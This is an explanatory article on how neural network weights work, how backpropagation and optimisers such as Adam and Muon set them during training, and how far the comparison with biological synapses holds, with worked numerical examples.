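# Neural Networks as Learned Weighted Connections: How Training Sets the Weights and What Can Be Read from Them

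## What does a weighted connection do in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program built from many small units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has its own number, called a weight, which multiplies any number passing along that connection. The units follow simple, fixed rules, so two networks with the same layout can do entirely different jobs if their weights differ. Training sets the weights automatically through a very long series of small corrections. Programs that recognise photographs and the language models behind today's chatbots both work this way.

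The name "neural network" comes from a simplified model of the nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, and people still compare weights to synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) write in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that modern work on language no longer draws on these biological origins. The rest of this section describes only arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition.

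### One neuron

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by the weight on that connection, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result y is the neuron's activation. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5. The three products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and adding the bias brings the sum to 0.87. Here f is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It maps 0.87 to 0.70.

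A larger input raises the total if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Increasing an input by one changes the total by exactly the weight, so a weight of zero amounts to having no connection. A connection's contribution on a particular occasion depends on both the weight and the input. In the example, the largest weight (0.9) made the smallest contribution (0.09) because its input was small.

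Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a simpler function than the sigmoid, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With a ReLU, the bias works as a threshold. If the bias is −1, the neuron outputs zero until its weighted inputs add up to more than 1. While the sum stays below 1, small changes in the inputs don't affect the output, however large the weights are.

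### A network small enough to check by hand

The function XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the kind then in use, which outputs 1 if its total is above zero and 0 otherwise, cannot compute XOR.

The proof starts with both inputs off, where the total is b. The unit must stay off, so b must be zero or less. With only one input on, the unit must turn on, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is then also above zero. Subtracting b, which is zero or negative, cannot lower that sum, so w₁ + w₂ + b is above zero too. This is the total with both inputs on, so the unit would turn on when it should stay off.

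Two layers are enough to get round this. The following network has weights that a person chose, and Jurafsky and Martin credit it to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues (their output unit applies a ReLU as well, which changes none of the results):

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
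| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden unit, h₁, counts how many inputs are on. (A hidden unit is one between the input and the output.) The second, h₂, has the same incoming weights, but its bias of −1 keeps it at zero until both inputs are on. The most important weight here is the −2 between h₂ and the output. When both inputs are on, h₁ adds 2 to the output and h₂ adds −2 through that weight, so the output is 0.

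If that one weight is changed from −2 to −1 and the others stay the same, the outputs become 0, 1, 1, 1, so the network computes "at least one". If it is changed to 0, the outputs become 0, 1, 1, 2, so the network counts the active inputs.

### From neurons to layers

A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs and work side by side. Its weights fit naturally into a table of numbers, a matrix, with one row for each neuron. In the XOR network the row for h₁ is (1, 1) and the row for h₂ is also (1, 1). If x stands for the list of inputs, W for the matrix and b for the list of biases, the whole hidden layer is

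h = ReLU(Wx + b)

where the ReLU acts on each entry separately. Reading along a row of W gives everything that flows into one neuron, and reading down a column gives everything that one input sends out. The output layer here has a single row, (1, −2). Real layers differ from this mainly in having thousands of rows and columns.

The ReLU may look like a minor detail, but the second layer would be useless without it. Two layers that only multiply and add give

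W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

and the right-hand side is a single layer, with W₂W₁ as its matrix. The same goes for a hundred layers. In the XOR network, taking out both ReLUs leaves y = (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x₁ − x₂. The outputs are then 2, 1, 1, 0, and the case with both inputs off has gone wrong. It went right before only because the ReLU held h₂ at zero when its total was −1.

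### How a transformer is put together

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a particular arrangement of such layers. A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. This vector is the starting value of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each position in the text has its own stream. Every later layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

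The layers are grouped into blocks, usually 12 to 96 or more of them (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*). Each block has an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. In the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", information from "chicken" and "road" helps the model process "it", since the pronoun could still refer to either. A head uses three weight matrices to compute three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "it" with the key at every position up to that point and turns the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one. It then multiplies each value by its proportion and adds the results, and a fourth matrix converts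 the sum into a vector that goes into the stream at "it". Much of the literature calls the proportions "attention weights", but here they count as activations because the model computes them afresh for every text, and only the four matrices hold weights.

The MLP layer contains the neurons. It processes each position separately and applies the same weights at every position, though each block has its own weights. In the original 2017 transformer, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the stream had 512 numbers and each MLP layer had 2,048 neurons. Each neuron therefore had 512 incoming weights, which determined what pattern in the stream activated it, and 512 outgoing weights, which determined what it added to the stream when active. Each MLP layer had about 2.1 million of these weights, in a model that would now be very small.

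After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, which strongly favours the highest score. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with six scores, the highest, 3.2, receives a probability of 0.74, and the second highest, 1.2, only about 0.10.

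### The gated neuron

The MLP neurons of the original transformer were ReLU neurons like those in the XOR network. Most recent open models use something a little more complicated, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. A gated neuron has two sets of incoming weights instead of one, and so computes two weighted sums of the same input. It passes the first through a function called Swish and then multiplies the two:

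activation = Swish(g · x) × (u · x), where Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z)

Here g · x means the sum of the inputs x weighted by g. This design is called SwiGLU, and it normally has no biases. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) uses W_gate for the matrix of the weights g of all the neurons in a layer, W_up for the matrix of their weights u, and W_down for the matrix of their outgoing weights.

Swish resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values close to zero, so the first sum acts roughly as a gate that decides how much of the second gets through. For example, Swish turns a gate sum of 2 into about 1.76, so the activation is about 5.3 if the second sum is 3 and about −5.3 if it is −3. With a gate sum of −2, the gate is nearly shut, and a second sum of 3 gives an activation of about −0.7.

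Reading a neuron's purpose from its weights requires knowing which signs its activation can take. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so its outgoing weights can only change a given word's score in one direction. A gated neuron's activation can also be negative, so weights that raise a word's score when the activation is positive lower it when the activation is negative. A description that covers only one sign leaves out part of what the neuron does.

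Shazeer compared the designs in a 12-layer model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. Gated layers need three matrices where ungated layers need two, so he cut the neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 in the gated layers to keep the number of weights equal. After full training, log-perplexity, an error measure where lower is better, was 1.677 for ReLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. He ran the full training only once per design, but he also ran four shorter trainings of each. In those, the gap was about 0.05 and the variation between runs was 0.01 or less, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

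Removing Swish and multiplying the two plain sums gave 1.648, still better than ReLU. The product of two sums is already nonlinear, so these layers do not collapse into one the way plain layers do. A single neuron of this kind can compute XOR. If both sums are x₁ − x₂, their product is 0, 1, 1, 0 on the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

Shazeer offered no explanation for why gating helps and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. It lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

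### Weights, activations and the parts people look for

Weights and activations are both numbers inside the network and are easy to confuse. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. Activations exist only while the network is processing an input, and they change with it. In the XOR network, the −2 is a weight, whereas h₂ is an activation that is 0 on three of the inputs and 1 on the fourth. The weights and biases together are called parameters.

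A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. For example, the second hidden unit of the XOR network represents the feature "both inputs are on". In larger networks, a feature often corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of activation across many neurons, rather than to a single unit. This pattern can be present strongly, weakly or not at all.

A circuit is a set of features or units, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The XOR network is a complete circuit. One unit counts the inputs that are on, another detects when both are on, and the −2 weight cancels the count in that case.

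Ablation means removing part of a network, or setting it to zero, to see how the output changes. Ablating h₂ changes the outputs from 0, 1, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 2. Only the last output changes, so someone who tested only the first three inputs would wrongly conclude that h₂ does nothing.

### Why the weights alone explain so little

Anyone can download the weights of an open model. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters and uses roughly 32 billion of them to process each token. Together with the program that runs the model, these parameters determine every score it produces for a given text.

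But Elhage and colleagues observe that the makers and users of large models routinely discover abilities in them, some of them harmful, even years after training. The makers had every weight the whole time. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a transformer to working back from a compiled program, the raw instructions that a machine executes, to source code that a person can follow. A programmer can easily run the compiled program without learning how it works.

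Weights are hard to interpret partly because there are so many of them, and partly because the size of one weight means little without the weights before and after it. For example, multiplying the incoming weights and bias of h₂ by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten changes the outgoing weight from −2 to −0.2 but leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. Whether a connection has any effect also depends on the input, because a ReLU that outputs zero passes on no signal from its incoming connections.

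The XOR network was easy to read mostly because its two inputs were labeled. A neuron halfway through a language model takes its input from a stream of numbers that dozens of earlier layers have added to, and none of those numbers is labeled.

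## How does training decide which connections to strengthen?

A person chose each weight in the XOR network for a known purpose, but a language model has far too many weights for that. Its developers start with random weights and have a program correct them. The program runs the network on an example and measures how wrong the output is. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Training a large model repeats this hundreds of thousands of times, with many examples in each round.

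### Loss, gradient and learning rate

The measure of how wrong the output is must be a single number, called the loss. For a network with one output y and a known target t, a common choice is half the squared error:

L = ½(y − t)²

The loss is zero when the output equals the target and grows faster the further apart they are. The ½ only cancels a factor of 2 that appears later.

With the example held fixed, the loss depends on nothing but the weights. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, written ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly and all the others stay put. If ∂L/∂w is 3, raising w by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. Lowering the loss therefore means moving each weight against its own entry:

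w := w − η ∂L/∂w

The sign := means "replace with", and η (eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number that people choose. This procedure is called gradient descent.

Backpropagation finds every entry of the gradient with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The gradient could also be found by nudging each weight in turn, running the network again and measuring how the loss changed, but for a model like Kimi K2, with its trillion parameters, a single correction would then take a trillion runs.

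### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Take a network with inputs xᵢ, hidden neurons hⱼ and one output y. Let wⱼᵢ be the weight from input i to hidden neuron j, and vⱼ the weight from hidden neuron j to the output. Without biases, the forward run is

zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ
hⱼ = f(zⱼ)
y = Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ

The backward pass uses the chain rule from calculus. When a change passes through several steps, the overall rate of change is the product of the rates at each step. The pass starts from the loss, which changes at the rate y − t as y increases. This rate is the error signal at the output, δₒᵤₜ.

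A small rise in vⱼ raises y by hⱼ times as much, so

∂L/∂vⱼ = δₒᵤₜ × hⱼ

For the first layer the path is longer. A small rise in the total zⱼ changes hⱼ at the rate f′(zⱼ), the slope of f at that point, and a rise in hⱼ changes y at the rate vⱼ. Multiplying these gives an error signal for the hidden neuron:

δⱼ = δₒᵤₜ × vⱼ × f′(zⱼ)

For a ReLU, the slope is 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative. Finally, a rise in wⱼᵢ raises zⱼ by xᵢ times as much, so

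∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = δⱼ × xᵢ

The results for the two layers have the same form, and putting them into the update rule gives

change in weight = −η × (error signal at the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit)

A bias follows the same rule, with the sender's activity fixed at 1. The product looks a little like Hebb's rule for synapses, but Hebb's rule multiplies two activities and does not use an error.

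In deeper networks, a neuron usually feeds many others, and its error signal is the sum over all of them:

δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ

The program computes each layer's error signals from those of the layer after it, so it doesn't have to trace each path from a weight to the output separately. Attention heads and gated neurons need longer formulas, but each step in those formulas also has a known slope. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every position in a text, so the gradient for each of those weights is the sum of the contributions from every position.

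### One training step in full

Suppose the inputs are x = (1, 2). Hidden neuron h₁ has incoming weights (0.5, 0.25) and h₂ has (0.5, −0.5). Both use a ReLU. Their output weights are 0.8 and 0.6, the target is 1.2 and the learning rate is 0.1.

In the forward pass, the total at h₁ is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, so h₁ is 1. The total at h₂ is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the ReLU sets h₂ to 0. The output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, which is 0.4 too low, so the loss is ½ × 0.4² = 0.08.

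Running backwards, the error signal at the output is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. At h₁ it is −0.4 × 0.8 × 1 = −0.32. At h₂ it is −0.4 × 0.6 × 0 = 0, because the slope of the ReLU is zero there. Every change follows from these three numbers:

| Connection | Before | Error at receiver | Activity of sender | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | 0.5 | −0.32 | 1 | +0.032 | 0.532 |
| x₂ to h₁ | 0.25 | −0.32 | 2 | +0.064 | 0.314 |
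| x₁ to h₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ to h₂ | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| h₁ to output | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1 | +0.04 | 0.84 |
| h₂ to output | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

With the new weights, h₁ is 0.532 + 0.628 = 1.16 and the output is 0.84 × 1.16, or about 0.974. The loss has fallen from 0.08 to about 0.025.

The weight from x₂ to h₁ changed twice as much as the weight from x₁ because x₂ was twice as large. Nothing attached to h₂ changed. Turning h₂ on would have helped, since its output weight is positive and the output was too low. But its total was −0.5, so a tiny change to its incoming weights would have left the total below zero and the output unchanged. The gradient only measures the effect of tiny changes, so h₂'s weights won't change until an input activates it.

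The learning rate has to be small because of the same limitation. With η = 0.5 instead of 0.1, every change is still in the right direction but five times as large, so the output overshoots the target and reaches 1.8. The loss rises to 0.18, more than double its starting value.

If the target were 0.4 instead of 1.2, the output of 0.8 would be 0.4 too high. The error signals would have the same sizes but opposite signs, so training would weaken the connections it strengthened for a target of 1.2. The weights into h₁ would fall to 0.468 and 0.186, its output weight would fall to 0.76, and the new output would be about 0.638.

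### Why "strengthen" is a loose word

The update rule raises or lowers a weight, and whether that strengthens the connection depends on whether the weight was positive or negative. If h₁'s output weight had been −0.8 and the target −1.2, the output would have been −0.8 and the update would have moved the weight to −0.84. That decrease would have strengthened the connection, because h₁ would then lower the output more than before.

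A weight can also change sign. With a gradient of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.1, a weight of 0.02 becomes −0.02, so a connection that raised its receiver's total now lowers it.

A single correction can strengthen one connection into a neuron and weaken another. Suppose the original network receives the input (2, 1), which activates h₂, and the target is 1.7. The output is 1.3, again 0.4 too low, and the error signal at h₂ is −0.24. Both of h₂'s incoming weights increase, from 0.5 to 0.548 and from −0.5 to −0.476. This strengthens the positive connection and weakens the negative one, and both changes make h₂ more active on this input.

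### How people found the rule

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, used units that were either on or off, and its rule changed the weights only after a mistake. If a unit stayed off when it should have been on, the rule added each input to the corresponding weight. If the unit was on when it should have been off, the rule subtracted each input instead. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff at Stanford compared the target with the weighted sum before any threshold. Their delta rule changes each weight by η × (target − sum) × input, where η is the learning rate. This is gradient descent on the squared error of a single layer.

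Both rules need a target for the receiving unit, but a hidden neuron has none. An on/off unit also has a slope of zero everywhere except at its threshold, so the chain rule gives no usable gradient for the weights before it. Widrow's group built networks with several layers but never managed to train more than one layer of weights.

Several people solved this problem independently. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson developed close relatives of backpropagation in control theory around 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in a 1976 paper on rounding errors. Paul Werbos had developed it in the early 1970s, and in 1982 he applied it to multilayer networks in what is now the standard way. David Parker and Yann LeCun had each developed a version by 1985.

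*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a short letter to *Nature*, made backpropagation widely known. It showed that hidden neurons could learn useful roles that nobody had assigned to them. In one test, a network had to detect whether a row of six on/off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns, it did so with only two hidden neurons. One had the weights 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2, and the other had nearly the same weights with the signs reversed.

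A symmetrical pattern switches on inputs in mirrored pairs. The weights in each pair cancel, so both hidden units receive a total of zero from the inputs. Their negative biases keep them off, and the output unit's positive bias turns it on. The weight sizes, 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, are close to the ratio 1:2:4, so, as with binary digits, no combination of inputs on one side can cancel anything except its own mirror image. An asymmetrical pattern therefore always turns on one of the two hidden units, which shuts off the output unit.

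In a second test, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on facts about two matching family trees, one English and one Italian. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about nationality or generation. These inputs fed into a layer of six units. During training, one of the six learned mainly to separate the English from the Italians, another to encode generation, and another to encode the branch of the family. The network trained on 100 of the 104 facts and also got the remaining four right, though four facts are a small test.

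They acknowledged that gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse although a better set of weights exists elsewhere. In their experience, this rarely caused trouble except in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few connections created paths around such minima. They also wrote that the procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

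### Random starting weights and batches

Rumelhart and colleagues began with small random weights "to break symmetry". If h₁ and h₂ started with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would have the same activity and error signal on every example. They would therefore always receive identical corrections, and the network would in effect have one hidden neuron. Starting every weight at zero is worse because, in a two-layer ReLU network without biases, each product in the update rule contains a zero, so no weight ever changes.

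Current practice is similar. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a comparison of small language models, draws most weights from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, and starts biases at zero. Some matrices that write into the residual stream get smaller initial values in later layers, which limits how much the layers add to the stream at the start of training.

The 1986 experiments added up the gradient over every example before changing any weight. This is impractical with trillions of tokens of text, so today's programs compute the gradient on a sample of the data, called a mini-batch, and change the weights after each one. The gradient of a mini-batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate but requires more computation for each step.

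Batch sizes vary widely. *Does the Mixer Matter?* uses 8,192 predictions per step. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Flash model on 32 trillion tokens. The batches grew to 75.5 million tokens early on and stayed at that size for most of the run. At that size, 32 trillion tokens allow about 420,000 corrections. The learning rate rose to 0.00027 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for most of the run, and fell to a tenth of that at the end.

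### Momentum and Adam

The rule that turns gradients into weight changes is called an optimiser, and plain gradient descent is the simplest. Rumelhart and colleagues already improved on it with momentum, which adds a fraction α of the previous change to the current one:

Δw(t) = −η ∂L/∂w(t) + α Δw(t − 1)

With a momentum coefficient of α = 0.9, a constant gradient builds up to steps ten times as large as they would be without momentum, while a gradient that flips sign at every step leads to steps about half as large. Consistent signals therefore accumulate, and noise partly cancels.

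Adam, which dates from the mid-2010s, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (s). It then moves the weight by

Δw = −η × m / (√s + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero.) The division removes most of the effect of the gradient's size. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.64 and one with a steady gradient of 0.0064 both move by about η per step, while a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves. On the first step of the worked example, Adam would move all three of the active weights by 0.1, although their gradients were −0.32, −0.64 and −0.4.

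The product of the error signal and the sending neuron's activity is exactly the gradient for a weight, but only plain gradient descent changes the weight in direct proportion to that gradient. Momentum and Adam use a running average of gradients from earlier examples, so a weight can still change when its sending neuron is inactive.

### Weight decay

Most training programs also shrink the weights slightly at every step. In the form now standard, the update is

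w := (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

where u is the optimiser's proposed change and λ sets the strength of the decay, often 0.1. Adam with this kind of decay is called AdamW. At DeepSeek's main learning rate of 0.00027, the shrinkage is 0.0027% per step. A weight that never received a correction would lose half its size in about 26,000 steps.

Rumelhart and colleagues used weight decay in the family-tree network to make the weights easier to interpret. They shrank every weight by 0.2% after each change. After long training, a weight could keep its size only if the gradient kept counteracting the decay, so its final size showed how useful it was in reducing the error. This argument doesn't fully apply to Adam, where the decay balances a rescaled gradient, so a tiny but steady gradient can maintain a large weight.

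People long used weight decay mainly to stop a network from memorising its training data. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, argues that preventing memorisation matters little when the data far outnumber the weights, and that the main benefits now are steadier training and a lower final loss. He uses a single weight to show that constant decay also keeps a network from reaching the lowest loss. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and the decay strength λ is 0.1. Gradient descent with constant decay settles at about 0.91, where the pull towards zero balances the gradient.

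Apte's remedy is to reduce the decay as the learning rate falls. In his largest test, a model with 932 million parameters reached the same loss in 29% fewer steps than with constant decay. Its weights also ended up much larger, with a typical size of about 0.16 instead of 0.029. The two runs differed only in the decay rule, so the overall size of a model's weights partly reflects a setting in the training program. It is uncertain whether the saving holds for the largest models, which are far bigger than any he tested.

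### Muon and current practice

AdamW was the standard optimizer for nearly a decade, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Muon as its first serious challenger. AdamW rescales each weight's step separately, while Muon adjusts the update for a whole weight matrix at once.

For a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix is a column of error signals at the receivers times a row of activities at the senders. A batch adds up many of these patterns. We can use linear algebra to rewrite this sum as a set of independent patterns, each with its own strength, called a singular value. A few patterns are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon builds up momentum in the ordinary way and then sets all the strengths to roughly 1, so a pattern that had strength 0.1 moves the weights about as much as one that had strength 3.

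Finding the strengths exactly would take too long, so Muon repeatedly applies a formula that needs only matrix multiplication. In DeepSeek's version, the first eight of ten rounds quickly bring the strengths near 1. The last two rounds replace each strength s by 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵, which turns a strength of 0.7 into 0.97 and then 1.00.

DeepSeek used Muon for most of V4, citing faster progress and more stable training. It kept AdamW for the vectors that represent tokens, the final scoring matrix and some small groups of parameters. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large model, also names Muon as the main optimiser. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies Muon separately to each attention head's query weights and reports that the makers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3 have also found that this works better. According to Apte, the makers of large open models have largely settled on Muon.

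AdamW still trains the parameters that are not matrices, and *Does the Mixer Matter?* uses it for whole models. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) still calls Adam the dominant optimiser for language models. It attributes a known problem with switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning to Adam and Muon tending to reach different solutions. All this evidence comes from published methods, so it doesn't show which optimisers companies use for their closed models.

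Engineers also adjust training by hand. Muon tends to let attention scores grow too large, so the *Motif 3* team checked them every ten steps and scaled down the query and key weights of any head whose scores exceeded a threshold. While training V4, DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in the loss. Going back to an earlier copy of the weights helped only temporarily. Limiting the values inside the gated neurons and changing the timing of one part of the computation worked, though DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why.

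### Where the error signal comes from

Everything so far has assumed that there is a target. Developers train language models in several stages, and the backward pass works the same way in each. The stages differ in the error signal at the output, where the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary.

In pretraining, the target is the next token in an existing text, so nobody has to label the data. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The error signal at each token's score is that token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. In the earlier softmax example, the two highest-scoring tokens had probabilities of 0.74 and 0.10. If the text continued with the second of these, the loss would be 2.30. The error signal would be −0.90 at the correct token, so training would raise its score, and +0.74 at the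 highest-scoring token, so training would lower its score.

Every token in the text supplies a signal like this. *Nothing from Something* (2026) describes a model with 124 million parameters. Training adjusted them 98,000 times, each time using about 490,000 tokens. The model's final loss on ordinary web text was 2.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token. Spreading the probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

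Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as good answers to questions. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss and error-signal formula as pretraining, though developers often count the loss only on the answer. Some developers train only a small set of added weights, a method called low-rank fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, and a scoring procedure gives that answer a reward instead of comparing each token with a correct one. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others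 get 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Leaving aside some safeguards, the error signal at the token the model chose is the answer's advantage times (p − 1), where p is the probability the model gave that token. When the advantage is positive, this is next-token training on the model's own answer, scaled by the advantage. When it is negative, the signs flip and the answer's tokens become less likely. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so a sensible step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake, and only averaging over many answers can separate the two. If all the answers to a question succeed or all fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

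The reward can be anything a program can compute. For tasks with checkable answers, *DeepSeek-V4* describes rewards based on simple rules or test cases for code. DeepSeek also penalised length, and set different penalties for versions of the model meant to reason briefly or at length. For tasks without a clear answer, many developers train a separate model on human ratings to predict how good an answer is. DeepSeek instead had the model itself judge answers against written criteria, and trained it to judge better at the same time.

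DeepSeek used these methods to train more than ten specialist models and then combined them through distillation. The final model wrote its own text, and at each token the loss measured how far its probabilities were from those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek compared the probabilities of all roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so each position in the text supplied an error signal for every possible next token. Estimating the difference from the chosen token alone takes less computation, but DeepSeek found that such estimates were noisy and often made training unstable.

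## How far does the comparison with synapses hold?

Every training method so far uses a program outside the network to calculate an error signal for each neuron and change the weights accordingly. A brain has no such program, so its synapses can only change in response to signals that physically reach them. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1980s about whether anything like backpropagation could work under that restriction.

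The rest of the comparison is less controversial. Brains and artificial networks both consist of many units that combine signals from many others. Synapses, like weights, vary in strength by degrees, and animals learn largely by changing the strengths of their synapses. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* treats layers of weighted sums as consistent with models of the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and presents the training procedure as the main difficulty. Nerve cells send spikes, brief pulses of nearly fixed size, whereas artificial neurons send numbers. Modellers usually handle this difference by letting an activation represent a firing rate, the number of spikes per second.

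### Synapses that change with use

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire. The usual formula is

Δw = η · pre · post

where "pre" is the activity of the sending cell and "post" that of the receiving cell. Firing rates are never negative, so this rule can only strengthen connections, and a stronger connection makes the receiver more active, which strengthens it further. Working models therefore add some way of weakening synapses or limiting their total strength.

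Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo found a lasting change of this kind in 1973. They sent rapid bursts of electrical pulses along a pathway into the hippocampus of rabbits, and the cells there responded more strongly to single pulses for hours afterwards, an effect called long-term potentiation. Slow, prolonged stimulation can cause the opposite, long-term depression. At many synapses both depend on the NMDA receptor, a channel that opens only if the sender has just released its chemical signal ("pre") and the receiver is already electrically active ("post"). The open channel lets in calcium. A large, quick rise in calcium leads the receiving cell to add receptors of another type at that synapse, while a small, slow rise leads it to remove some.

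The order of the spikes matters too. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sender fires shortly before the receiver and weakens if the sender fires shortly after. This strengthens inputs that could have helped cause the receiver to fire. In a common model, the effect decays exponentially with the gap between the spikes, with a time constant of roughly 20 milliseconds. A gap of 10 milliseconds then has 61% of the maximum effect, and a gap of 60 milliseconds has 5%.

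None of this depends on whether the resulting behaviour was any good. Three-factor rules add a signal M for that purpose:

Δw = η · M · pre · post

The best-known candidate for M is dopamine, which certain cells release over wide areas of the brain when a reward is better than expected. Rewards often arrive late, so these models assume that a recently active synapse keeps a temporary chemical mark, which dopamine turns into a lasting change. *Operant conditioning of motor cortex neurons reveals neuron-subtype-specific responses* describes reward-dependent spike timing as part of how animals learn to control single neurons, but says the full mechanism is unknown.

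### Where the error term comes from

Backpropagation also multiplies the sender's activity by something at the receiver. For a hidden neuron j with input xᵢ and output hⱼ, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Change in the weight from i to j | What the synapse must have access to |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb | η · xᵢ · hⱼ | The activity of the two cells it joins |
| Three-factor | η · M · xᵢ · hⱼ | The same, and one signal sent to all cells |
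| Backpropagation | −η · xᵢ · f′(zⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ | The activity of the two cells, the error of every neuron that j feeds, and the weight of each of those connections |

The factor f′(zⱼ) depends only on the receiving neuron's own state, so backpropagation has the form of a three-factor rule. The third factor is the sum, which differs from neuron to neuron and comes from later layers.

In the training step worked through earlier, the inputs were 1 and 2, h₁ was 1 and the learning rate was 0.1. Hebb's rule would raise the two weights into h₁ by 0.1 and 0.2, whatever the target. Backpropagation raised them by 0.032 and 0.064 when the target was 1.2, and lowered them by the same amounts when it was 0.4.

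A broadcast signal lets a network learn from its mistakes, but slowly. If a million neurons all receive the same reward, the only evidence of one neuron's contribution is how the reward varies with that neuron's activity, and variation in the other 999,999 adds noise. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, note that this noise grows with the number of neurons. When they gave every neuron in a small network the same reward signal, the network learned much more slowly than with backpropagation.

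### Copies of the forward weights

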